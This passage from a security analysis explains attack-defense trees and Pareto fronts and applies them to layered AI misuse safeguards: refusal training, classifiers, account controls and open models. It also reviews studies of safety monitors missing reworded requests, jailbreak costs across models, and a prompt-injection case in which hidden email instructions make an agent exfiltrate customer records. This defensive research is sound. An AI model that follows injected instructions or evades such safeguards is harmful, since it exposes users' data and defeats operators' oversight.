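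A company with a flexible budget would want to know about these jumps before deciding how much to spend. It could rerun the program for many budgets or compute the whole set of worthwhile trade-offs.

### The Pareto front

That set is the Pareto front, and computing it is the aim of Copae and colleagues. In their model, the defender commits to a defense set, and the attacker sees it and takes the cheapest attack that still works. If δ is the defense set, α a set of attack actions and S the structure function, the attacker pays

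```
r(δ)  =  the lowest cost_A(α) for which S(δ, α) = 1
```

or ∞ if no attack works. Every defense set therefore gives a pair of numbers, the defender's cost and r(δ). One pair dominates another if the defender pays no more and the attacker pays no less, with at least one of the two strictly better for the defender. The Pareto front contains the pairs that no other pair dominates.

In a small example from Copae and colleagues, with illustrative costs, an attacker's OR node has two branches. One attack costs 5, and a defense that costs 4 stops it. The other costs 10, and a defense that costs 8 stops it.

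| Defenses | Defender pays | Cheapest attack left | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | First | 5 |
| First only | 4 | Second | 10 |
| Second only | 8 | First | 5 |
| Both | 12 | None | ∞ |

Buying only the second defense is pointless, because the attacker will use the first attack. That leaves a front of (0, 5), (4, 10) and (12, ∞). A defender with a budget of 11 can do no better than one with a budget of 4, and should either save the other 7 units or raise the budget to 12.

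Copae and colleagues write that earlier work considered only the attacker's attributes, such as cost. This is true of earlier research on Pareto fronts, but not of Kordy and Wideł's program, which has a defense budget. Aslanyan and Nielson (2015), in *Pareto Efficient Solutions of Attack-Defence Trees*, looked for the best combinations of cost and probability of success for the player at the root. Their cost and probability calculations required trees in which no action appears twice. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, allowed repeated actions and could combine several of the attacker's attributes, such as cost, time and skill. In their worked example, they give every defense an infinite value for the attacker, so the result is the best attack against a defender who uses every defense. Neither paper plots the defender's spending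 against the attacker's.

### Working up from the bottom

Calculating r(δ) for every defense set takes too long if there are many defenses. For a true tree, in which no node has two parents, Copae and colleagues work up from the bottom and give each node a small front of number pairs instead of a single number. The first number in each pair is what the defender has spent in that part of the tree. The second is what the attacker must spend to achieve the goal at an attacker's node, or to make the defense fail at a defender's node.

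An attack that costs 5 starts with the single pair (0, 5). A defense that costs 4 starts with two pairs. If the defender doesn't buy it, the pair is (0, 0), because the attacker doesn't have to spend anything to defeat it. If the defender buys it, the pair is (4, ∞), because the attacker can't defeat it unless the tree contains a counter.

To combine two nodes, the algorithm takes every pair from one with every pair from the other. It always adds the defender's costs. What it does with the attacker's costs depends on the node:

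| Node | Attacker's costs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's OR | Take the smaller | One step is enough |
| Attacker's AND | Add | The attacker needs every step |
| Defender's OR | Add | The attacker must defeat every option |
| Defender's AND | Take the smaller | Defeating one part is enough |
| Attacker's goal with a counter | Add | The attacker must achieve the goal and defeat the counter |
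| Defender's goal with a counter | Take the smaller | The attacker can defeat the goal directly or use the counter |

The algorithm then deletes the dominated pairs before it moves up the tree. This is safe because a pair that is worse for the defender lower down can't become better higher up.

In the example with two branches, the first branch has the front (0, 5), (4, ∞) and the second has (0, 10), (8, ∞). Copae and colleagues' paper misprints (4, ∞) as (5, ∞), although the defense costs 4. Its final front is correct. At the OR, the four combinations are (0, 5), (4, 10), (8, 5) and (12, ∞). The first dominates the third, and removing the third leaves the same front as before.

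The storeroom burglary shows what happens when the attacker can counter a defense. Suppose that forcing the lock costs the thief 30, using a stolen key costs 50, and bribing the guard costs 100. The owner can spend 40 to hire the guard or 10 to fit a better lock that can't be forced.

1. The better lock turns "Force the lock" into (0, 30), (10, ∞).
2. The stolen key is (0, 50), so the OR of the two ways in gives (0, 30), (10, 50).
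3. The guard starts as (0, 0), (40, ∞). The bribe reduces the ∞ to 100, which gives (0, 0), (40, 100).
4. The thief has to get in and deal with the guard, so the costs add up to (0, 30), (10, 50), (40, 130), (50, 150).

An owner with a budget of 45 should hire the guard and keep the old lock. The guard adds the price of a bribe to every way in, although burglary remains possible.

The same procedure works for some other attributes. For skill, where only the hardest step counts, the analyst takes the larger value wherever the table lists "add".

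### When branches share a node

The bottom-up algorithm adds up the costs of each branch separately, so it fails if two branches share a node. Suppose that in the two-branch example a single defense, costing 4, stops both attacks. The true front is then (0, 5), (4, ∞). The algorithm would combine (0, 5), (4, ∞) with (0, 10), (4, ∞) and return (0, 5), (4, 10), (8, ∞). It counts the defense's cost twice and produces the impossible pair (4, 10), in which the defender has bought the defense for one branch but not the other.

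For trees with shared nodes, Copae and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, a flowchart in which each step checks one action and branches on whether it was done. Every route ends at either "attack succeeds" or "attack fails", and parts that would be identical appear only once. No route checks the same action twice, so the algorithm can't count its cost twice.

The calculation again runs from the end to the start. "Attack succeeds" has the pair (0, 0) and "attack fails" has (0, ∞). At a question about an attack action, the algorithm adds the action's cost to the "done" side and keeps the cheaper side. At a question about a defense, it adds the defense's cost to the "done" side, pools the pairs from both sides and deletes the dominated ones. With the shared defense, the first question is whether the defender has bought it. If so, every attack fails, which gives (4, ∞). If not, the cheapest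 attack costs 5, which gives (0, 5). These two pairs form the true front.

The diagram must place all the defenses before any of the attacks. The defender's choices are then fixed before the first attack is considered, so taking the cheaper side at each attack gives the attacker's best response to those choices. If the attacks came first, the defender could see which attack was coming and pay only for the defense that stops it. In the original two-branch example, 8 would then be enough to stop either attack on its own, whereas a defender who has to commit in advance needs 12.

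This rule can make the decision diagram larger than necessary. The diagram's size can depend heavily on the order of its questions, and the order that gives the smallest diagram for a given tree may mix attacks and defenses.

Copae and colleagues timed their algorithms on trees with up to 325 nodes and found that the algorithms could handle several hundred nodes. As with the integer program, this doesn't guarantee a quick answer for every tree of that size. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (2024), Copae also tried integer linear programming to compute the front and found no single best algorithm.

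In the worst case, a tree with n defenses has a front with 2^n points. For example, n different alarms might protect a safe, with prices of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the attacker can disable each one for the same amount the owner paid for it. Every set of alarms then has a different price, and each extra unit the owner spends costs the attacker one more unit. No set dominates any other, so all 2^n are on the front, and just listing them takes exponential time. Real fronts may be much shorter, since a front can have only one point for each amount the defender could spend. If all prices are whole thousands of dollars and the full set costs $50,000, the front has at most 51 points.

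### The bank-account thief

Copae and colleagues also used invented costs to calculate the front for the thief who wants money from a bank account. The victim can secure transfers with codes sent by text message, at a cost of 20, or hide the keypad with one hand when typing the PIN at a cash machine, at a cost of 30. The tree also includes a strong password.

| Victim's defenses | Victim pays | Thief's cheapest attack | Thief pays |
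|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fake website, then a transfer | 80 |
| Text-message codes | 20 | Watch the PIN, steal the card, withdraw cash | 90 |
| Codes and hidden keypad | 50 | Fake website, steal the phone, then a transfer | 140 |

The victim should get the codes first, although they raise the thief's cost by only 10. Hiding the keypad without getting the codes would achieve nothing, since the fake website would still work for 80. The strong password doesn't appear on the front because it only stops guessing, and the thief has cheaper options. The thief's cost can't exceed 140 at any budget, since the victim has no defense against phone theft.

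Counting the fake website twice, once for the username and once for the password, would change the front to (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165) and wrongly suggest hiding the keypad first.

Kordy and Wideł's approach selects different defenses on the same tree if the goal is to stop as many attacks as possible. Wideł lists four attack strategies that the victim can stop and three that the victim can't. In one of the four, the thief guesses the username and password and steals the phone, and only a strong password stops this. A victim who wants to stop all four therefore has to pay for a strong password as well, even though it doesn't make the cheapest attack more expensive. The attack that costs 140 is one of the three that the defense semantics leaves out, so the integer program can't show that the thief's cost stops rising at 140.

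### What both methods assume

Some of the assumptions behind these results are explicit, while others follow from the definitions.

| Assumption | Kordy and Wideł | Copae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions always succeed | Stated | Follows from the structure function |
| A defense is either on or off | Follows from the 0-or-1 variables | Follows from the structure function |
| The attacker sees every defense | Not stated, but needed to predict the cheapest attack | Stated |
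| Each side moves once | Follows from the single choice of defenses | Stated, with the defender first |
| Costs are known | Taken as given | Taken as given |
| No action appears twice | Stated | Needed only for the bottom-up algorithm |

In a 2019 thesis, Wideł removed the last restriction from the integer program. The program assumes that every defense succeeds, which Wideł concedes is "almost never the case" in practice. Wideł also sketches a version in which each defense works with some probability and the program maximizes the expected result, but attack actions still always succeed.

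If a defense has several settings, as a classifier does, the analyst has to enter each setting as a separate defense. The defender could then select two contradictory settings at once.

The assumption that the attacker sees every defense is cautious, because it can understate what an attacker spends. In the two-branch example, an attacker who doesn't know about the first defense might waste 5 on the first attack before paying 10 for the second, a total of 15, but the front records a cost of 10. The gap can be large if there are many defenses to discover, but a defender who relies on this gap is assuming that the defenses will stay secret.

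Costs are the hardest input to check. For the power meter, Fila and Wideł asked seven people with backgrounds similar to the imagined student's to estimate the values for each attack action. They averaged the probability estimates and usually settled other differences by discussion. They acknowledge that exact values are almost never available and that errors accumulate in the final result. A modest error can change which defense to buy first. If the fake website cost the bank-account thief 85 instead of 70, the cheapest attack on an undefended account would be to watch the victim type the PIN, and the victim should hide the keypad before paying for the codes.

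## How can refusal training, classifiers and account controls be drawn in one tree?

A small invented example can show all three safeguards in one tree. An attacker wants help with a task that the developer of a hosted model prohibits. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers reach it through an account. The attacker can ask this model or download a weaker open model, whose maker has published the files needed to run it. All numbers in the example are illustrative. They measure the developer's spending in arbitrary budget units and the attacker's effort in hours, as in the evasion cost of Clymer and colleagues.

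```
Obtain usable help with a prohibited task    attacker's goal (OR)
 |-- Ask the hosted model                    attacker, 2 hours
 |    :.. Stop the request                   developer (OR)
 |         |-- Refusal training              developer, 1 unit
 |         |    :.. Evade refusal training   attacker, 10 hours
 |         |-- Classifier                    developer, 3 units
 |         |    :.. Evade the classifier     attacker, 30 hours
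 |         |-- Account controls              developer, 2 units
 |              :.. Evade account controls   attacker, 15 hours
 |-- Use a weaker open model                 attacker, 40 hours
```

Refusal training, classifiers and account controls all attach to the node "Ask the hosted model", which covers both sending the request and receiving an answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats training a model to refuse as a model-level measure, and monitoring and access restrictions as system-level ones. The tree omits this distinction because all three safeguards counter the same step.

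The tree treats each evasion step as a basic action and doesn't describe how the attacker carries it out. The calculation needs only the hours each step takes, and listing working techniques would help attackers.

### Why the layers form an OR

Refusal training, the classifier and account controls belong under an OR, even though the developer runs all three. The label on a node describes what is enough to achieve its goal, and one working safeguard is enough to stop a request. The attacker therefore has to evade every safeguard the developer has deployed, as with Bob's two ways to encrypt his disk. With all three in place, using the hosted model takes the attacker an illustrative 2 + 10 + 30 + 15 = 57 hours.

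If the analyst drew an AND by mistake, the tree would imply that the attacker needs to evade only the easiest of the three safeguards, taking an illustrative 12 hours. It would also imply that a developer who used only two of them would get no protection.

Adding up the hours is also an assumption, though a plausible one for account controls, which Clymer and colleagues propose to test separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever they would have been banned. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

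Refusal training and classifiers are harder to separate, because a single request has to get past both. The sum is too low if inputs that defeat each layer separately can't be combined into one that defeats both, and too high if both layers have the same weakness.

### The eight defense sets

Three safeguards make eight possible defense sets. As before, the attacker responds with the cheapest route. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

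| Defense set | Developer pays | Hosted model | Open model | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Refusal training | 1 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| Account controls | 2 | 17 | 40 | 17 |
| Classifier | 3 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| Refusal training, account controls | 3 | 27 | 40 | 27 |
| Refusal training, classifier | 4 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Classifier, account controls | 5 | 47 | 40 | 40 |
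| All three | 6 | 57 | 40 | 40 |

The Pareto front is (0, 2), (1, 12), (2, 17), (3, 32), (4, 40), which the bottom-up algorithm also returns.

A developer who already has refusal training and a classifier gains nothing by adding account controls. The extra 2 units raise the time needed to use the hosted model from 42 to 57 illustrative hours, but the attacker has already switched to the open model, which takes 40. Such waste is hard to spot by looking at each layer separately. This comparison may undervalue account controls, though, since a ban also affects whatever the attacker tries next.

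The front is also a poor guide to the order in which to add safeguards. Account controls are the best use of 2 units, but the best sets for 3 and 4 units leave them out. A developer who spent 2 units on account controls and later had one more could only add refusal training, for a total of 27 illustrative hours. Starting again with the classifier would give 32 hours.

### The branch that nobody defends

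The open model has nothing attached to it in the tree because the hosted model's developer has no control over it. Even the open model's maker has little control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that anyone who has the model can trivially disable external safeguards such as classifiers. People have also fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The maker can't monitor what users do with their copies, or recall the model once it has spread.

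The illustrative 40 hours cover getting the open model to run and working with its poorer answers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. A novice with less than $30,000 might have to use a smaller model.

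It is less clear how much poorer the answers would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. The gap can be small on a particular task. The same paper reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

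The developer cannot raise the attacker's minimum time above the time this branch takes, and small changes in that time alter the advice. If the open model took an illustrative 50 hours instead of 40, adding account controls to the other two safeguards would raise the attacker's minimum from 42 hours to 50. If open models improved until the branch took 25 hours, the classifier alone would raise the minimum to that limit, and any further spending would be wasted. The tree also requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether the weaker model's help is "usable". If it isn't, the branch disappears, and an attacker facing all three safeguards needs 57 hours.

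### When one evasion beats two layers

The example gives each safeguard its own evasion step, but in real systems one step may defeat several defenses. Copae and colleagues show this in a tree about stealing a user's data. In their tree, regular software updates protect against two different attacks, and the attacker can disable the updates with a single action.

There is evidence that AI safeguards share weak points. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways with the same intent. The model under test refused 344 of them in one wording and answered them in another. A developer most needs a classifier for these requests, yet the best of four classifiers missed 153 of the 344 and the worst missed 321. When Karne combined seven monitors without allowing more false alarms overall, they missed 184, which is more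 than the best classifier missed alone. The weakness can be at least partly repaired, since retraining one classifier on varied wordings raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24 to 89 percent.

The analyst represents a shared weakness by putting the same evasion step under both safeguards, as a clone. Suppose the 30-hour evasion of the classifier also defeats refusal training. The illustrative front changes to (0, 2), (1, 12), (2, 17), (3, 32), (5, 40). Refusal training now adds nothing to the classifier, because the same step defeats both. The developer needs the classifier and account controls to reach the 40-hour ceiling, so account controls, which had looked like a waste of money, are now worth buying, and refusal training looks like the waste instead. The bottom-up algorithm would miss this because it would count the shared step twice.

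An analyst therefore needs to know how the layers perform together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran attacks against seven safeguards around small open models, first separately and then as a stack. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, more attacks got through the stack than predicted by combining the separate results. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, so the size of the error may not carry over to current systems, but their argument for testing the assembled stack does. That makes attack-defense trees harder to use, because much of their appeal is that the analyst can estimate each step once and let the algorithm combine the estimates. Three safeguards can be combined in eight ways, so they would need at most eight tests of whole stacks, and each further safeguard would double that number.

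### How finely to divide a step

"Evade the classifier" is one step in the example, although many developers run one classifier on requests and another on answers. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018), which formalizes attack trees in software for checking proofs, warns that splitting a step into more detailed ones, called refinement, changes only the drawing. It doesn't guarantee that the detailed attack is possible if the broad one is, or the other way round.

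A split can change the result even when it keeps all the totals the same. Suppose the request classifier costs 1 unit and takes 12 hours to evade, while the answer classifier costs 2 units and takes 18 hours. Together they still cost 3 units and take 30 hours to evade, but the developer can now buy one without the other. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Budget | Best set with one classifier | Attacker pays | Best set with two classifiers | Attacker pays |
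|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal training | 12 | Request classifier | 14 |
| 2 | Account controls | 17 | Refusal training, request classifier | 24 |
| 3 | Classifier | 32 | Both classifiers | 32 |
| 4 | Refusal training, classifier | 40 | Refusal training, both classifiers | 40 |

Account controls have now dropped off the front altogether, although nothing about them has changed.

A sensible rule is to divide a defense only into parts the developer can deploy separately, and an evasion only into parts someone can measure separately. These limits can conflict when, for example, a developer can switch off the answer classifier and keep the other classifier, but testers who attack the whole system get only one measurement for both.

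Adding detail to a tree also takes work. *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM* (Fraile, Ford and colleagues) describes how four experts spent six days on a tree for a cash machine in a gas station. One branch alone, about connecting a rogue device to the machine, covered 900 attacks. It is useful to represent so many attacks compactly, but nobody is likely to review them one by one.

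### Which routes to include

The attacker could also go to another company's hosted model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026 and found that the cost of breaking their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither random search nor combinations of techniques chosen by experts produced one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used a fixed set of common techniques and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so they show that some models were easy to break but don't prove that the others were secure.

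If an attacker could get usable help from another provider's model in 15 hours (an illustrative figure), the front in the example would shrink to (0, 2), (1, 12), (2, 15), and the classifier would not be worth adding. Taken literally, this would mean that careful developers should lower their safeguards to match the weakest competitor.

The advice follows from the choice of root. An attacker can "obtain usable help with a prohibited task" from anyone's model, so the tree measures how much one developer's spending makes the world safer if other developers change nothing. A developer who wants to know how well its own model resists misuse should use a root such as "obtain help from this model" and leave out the open model and the competitors. A regulator would want the broad root, and could treat the other provider's safeguards as defenses with their own price. Shostack (2014) warns in *Threat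 Modeling* that attack trees tend to turn up many problems their builder cannot fix. One remedy is to draw the tree for someone who can fix them.

Another route is to stay on the hosted model but split the task into parts that look harmless. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that judging requests one at a time can miss this, and calls for controls that consider a user's requests together. It cites GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a real case.

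This route needs a place in the tree where refusal training and the classifier don't counter it. Account controls can move up a level because they apply to the user rather than to a single request.

```
Obtain usable help with a prohibited task    attacker's goal (OR)
 |-- Get help from the hosted model          attacker (OR)
 |    |-- Ask for the whole task             attacker, 2 hours
 |    |    :.. Stop the request              developer (OR)
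 |    |         |-- Refusal training         developer, 1 unit
 |    |         |    :.. Evade it            attacker, 10 hours
 |    |         |-- Classifier               developer, 3 units
 |    |              :.. Evade it            attacker, 30 hours
 |    |-- Ask in harmless-looking parts      attacker, 20 hours
 |    :.. Account controls                   developer, 2 units
 |         :.. Evade them                    attacker, 15 hours
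 |-- Use a weaker open model                 attacker, 40 hours
```

This higher position matters here, though it would have made no difference in the first tree, which had only one way to use the hosted model. With the same illustrative costs, the front becomes (0, 2), (1, 12), (2, 17), (3, 27), (5, 35), and every set on it that costs 2 units or more includes account controls. Refusal training and the classifier together forced the attacker to the open model in the first tree, but here they leave a 20-hour route through the hosted one.

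The new front assumes that account controls can connect the parts even though no single request looks suspicious. If account controls only count flagged requests, they don't counter this route, and the attacker never needs more than the illustrative 20 hours.

### How to tell when the tree is complete

Each of these additions changed which safeguards to buy, so it matters whether the analyst has missed any others. Shostack offers no firm test for missing branches, because nobody can know in advance how many a node should have. A tree for a safe may omit pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer, and the drawing will not show the gap. The analyst can ask at each node whether there is another way to achieve its goal, and compare the tree with published lists of attacks.

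Fraile and colleagues did both more systematically than most. They started from the categories in industry reports on cash-machine crime, kept a list of attacks the tree ought to contain, and checked the list against the attacks the tree generated. At least two people checked every change.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks that combine into more than 100 million variants, and they say even this isn't exhaustive. In the example, all of these variants are ways to carry out a few evasion steps, so they affect how many hours a step takes but don't need their own branches. The much shorter list of routes to the goal is the one that needs checking.

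A more rigorous option is to generate the tree by computer. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) argues that hand-built trees rest on hidden assumptions about the attacker and the system, so it is impossible to tell how faithfully they capture the most relevant attacks. A tree generated from a formal model of the system can be guaranteed to cover every attack in that model. No formal model predicts how a large language model will respond to every input, but a developer could formally describe which traffic passes through which safeguard. A tree generated from that description would include unfiltered routes such as Anthropic's exchanges with contractors.

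The root is an OR node that belongs to the attacker, so a forgotten route can make the true time shorter than the tree's figure but never longer. The 40 illustrative hours in the original tree are therefore an upper limit, provided that the other estimates are right. The analyst also doesn't need to search for new routes that take more than 40 hours, because they can't change any point on the front.

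## What have researchers learned by applying these trees to language-model systems?

Researchers have drawn attack trees for several systems built on language models, but almost always to protect a system's owner or users from an intruder. As of December 2026, no published study appears to use an attack-defense tree to model the misuse of a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The closest is *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), which adds defenses to its trees, scores the attacks on a scale that security teams already use, and compares several sets of defenses.

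### A hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi analyze an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. It draws on medical records and uses outside tools such as translators and clinical databases. A component called the orchestrator plans the tasks, calls the tools and prepares prompts for the language model. They use a representative design rather than a working product because the method is meant for early development, when few details are settled.

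Each of the three trees models one attacker goal: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records, or cutting off access to the records. Each attack has two stages, preconditions and execution, joined by a sequential AND. The preconditions are what the attacker needs before the main attack is possible, such as control of a clinician's account. The execution is the main attack, such as entering a prompt that makes the assistant recommend the wrong drug. Strong authentication makes the preconditions harder to meet, and a prompt filter makes the execution harder.

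Nagaraja and Bahsi call these attack-defense trees, but a defense in them makes a step more difficult instead of cancelling it, as a counter would, and the attacker has no nodes for overcoming a defense. Their approach is close to Schneier's "what if" method, in which the analyst changes a number and recalculates. Unlike the structure function, it allows for defenses that only partly work.

### How the scoring works

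The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. One part of a CVSS rating is exploitability, which measures how easy a flaw is to use:

```
E  =  8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
```

| Factor | What it measures | Values in CVSS version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
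| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A higher score means an easier attack. The maximum is 3.89, for a simple attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by anyone else.

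Nagaraja and Bahsi score each basic action by analogy with a flaw in other software. They look for a similar flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and copy its ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the easiest one to exploit. Some attacks on language models have no close match, so for these they adapt the ratings of a comparable flaw and record their reasons.

The scores then move up the tree:

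| Node | Exploitability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OR | The highest among its children | The attacker picks the easiest option |
| AND | The lowest among its children | The hardest step decides |
| Preconditions, then execution | The lower of the two stages | The attacker must complete both |

Before applying the last rule, the analyst adjusts the attack complexity of the execution stage. It becomes low if more than half of the preconditions have low attack complexity, and high otherwise.

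As with skill, only the hardest step of an attack counts, so repeated actions don't distort the score. But an attack with ten easy steps scores the same as one easy step.

The harm enters the calculation only at the root. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), and CVSS combines them with the exploitability of the whole path:

```
Impact  =  6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
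Base    =  Impact + E, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place
```

Two trees can share a step when their lower nodes don't include harm. For example, hijacking a clinician's session is equally easy whether the attacker wants to change a diagnosis or read a record.

### The prompt-injection branch

In a prompt injection, an attacker feeds the model instructions that its operator did not intend. The hospital tree has five ways to gain control of what reaches the model, all under one OR:

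| Way in | Exploitability | Control | Exploitability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | Strong authentication | 1.23 |
| | | Strong authentication and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 | Software that detects intrusions on the computer | 2.22 |
| | | The same, with sessions tied to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious authorized user | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role | 1.23 |
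| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | Stricter encryption | 1.62 |

Without any controls, the OR node takes the highest score, 3.89. Four of the five entry routes have low complexity, so the execution does too. The attacker can enter the malicious prompt directly or hide it in material from a translator or knowledge base. Both options score 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi count only a high loss of integrity (0.56) as harm, which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The base score is 7.5, which CVSS classes as "High".

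Strong authentication raises the privileges an intruder needs from low to high, which cuts the score for hijacking an account from 2.84 to 1.23. The branch's score stays at 3.89 because the intruder can still hijack a computer.

### Comparing defense sets

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four defense sets for this branch. They give each control a single grade, from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), for the engineering work, equipment, running effort and inconvenience it involves.

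| Defense set | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Filter and restructure prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five ways in, and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

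Protecting computers helps only until account hijacking becomes the easiest way in. Filtering prompts is a reasonable alternative for a hospital that can't change its infrastructure. Requiring human approval for high-impact actions is expensive and doesn't improve the score once all five ways in have been made harder, but Nagaraja and Bahsi still see a case for it as a last safeguard.

Nagaraja and Bahsi repeat the exercise for attacks on the orchestrator, such as inserting an unauthorized task. Hardening either the execution stage or the preconditions lowers the path's score to 1.62, and hardening both lowers it no further. They regard this as an advantage, because a hospital can use it to avoid paying twice for the same reduction.

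That advice depends on counting only the harder stage. If the analyst measured the attacker's hours instead, the hours for the two stages would add up, and hardening either one would help. The same problem would arise with layered safeguards around an AI model. In the invented example, the classifier takes the longest to evade, so if only the hardest step counted, a developer with a classifier would gain nothing from refusal training or account controls.

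### Weaknesses in the method

Nagaraja and Bahsi don't search for the best defense set, which they say avoids checking an exponential number of combinations. But only about a dozen controls in this branch affect the score, so a computer could check every combination almost instantly. A search would have shown that no combination scores below 1.62 and that other combinations also reach it. For example, short-lived sessions alone reduce account hijacking to 1.62, so the second defense set in the table would score the same without strong authentication. A hospital would still have good reasons to keep strong authentication.

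A search for the best set of defenses within a budget would also need different cost figures. The four cost levels are only rankings, so two controls at level 2 don't add up to one at level 4, and the defense sets have ranges such as "2–3" instead of totals. Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for the largest reduction per unit of cost, which can't be calculated from rankings. Copae and colleagues' Pareto front also requires costs that can be added.

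The adjustment for attack complexity has a more basic flaw. It rates a stage by the majority of its ways in, although an attacker needs only one. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's example, the execution stage has two easy ways in, and the defender hardens one. That creates a tie, so the stage's complexity becomes "high", and with their ratings its exploitability falls from 2.84 to 1.62. The attacker can still use the other easy way in.

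They call the tie rule conservative, but it rates the attack as complex, which lowers the estimated risk. A cautious defender would assume that the attack is easy.

Under the majority rule, giving the attacker an extra option can lower the path's score, which is impossible under the structure function. If an analyst added three difficult ways in to the prompt-injection branch, making four easy and four difficult, the path's score would drop from 3.89 to 2.22, although hijacking a computer would be as easy as before. In the table of defense sets, the rule lowers the execution scores wherever all five ways in are hardened. The whole-path scores there would be the same without the rule, but it could mislead analysts who apply the method to other systems.

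The scores also differ little between attacks. Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 main branches have a base score of 7.5. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that scores on CVSS and three other scales varied little across 56 attacks on language models. Their ratings came from three language models, whose reasoning they checked themselves, so some of the uniformity may come from the raters. Nagaraja and Bahsi argued that combining attacks into paths would bring out the differences, but it mostly doesn't before defenses are added. They reply that the changes in scores once defenses are in place matter more than the starting scores, and that the trees show where each attack's difficulty lies.

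A companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), ranks harms better with a cruder scale. It draws attack trees without defenses for the same assistant and multiplies each harm's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorized procedures 12, and mixing up patients' information 9. The scores rest on the analysts' judgment, but they at least give a hospital an order in which to address the harms.

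Both papers use their scores to estimate likelihood, but neither scale gives probabilities. A drop in a path's score from 3.89 to 1.62 doesn't mean that attacks will succeed 58 percent less often. A hospital can't use the scores to predict how many attacks to expect or how much harm a control will prevent.

Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately don't lower exploitability when monitoring is added, reasoning that alerts, logs and audits limit the damage after an attack but don't make it harder for any single attack to succeed. This is consistent with how CVSS works, but it leaves open how much monitoring and bans should count when an attacker needs many attempts.

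### Other systems

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to study OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. In a hypothetical scenario, a developer uses OpenClaw to handle customer support for a booking service. A malicious customer e-mails an attachment containing hidden instructions, which cause the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out.

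The attacker has two objectives, manipulating the model and getting the data out. The analyst rates the likelihood of each objective by its most likely option, then combines the lower of the two ratings with the impact. The default setup scores 9, or "Very High". Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still e-mail the records or put them in an image link that the developer's chat program opens automatically. The score falls to 3 only when the developer both restricts whom the agent can e-mail and cleans up the links in its replies.

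Manipulation of the model remains highly likely throughout, because the agent has to read customers' e-mails. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what a manipulated agent can do is better than relying mainly on detecting malicious instructions. Limiting the agent also helps when there is no attacker. In another scenario, the model corrupts customers' bookings through a mistake in a database command, and giving the agent read-only access reduces that risk from 6 to 3.

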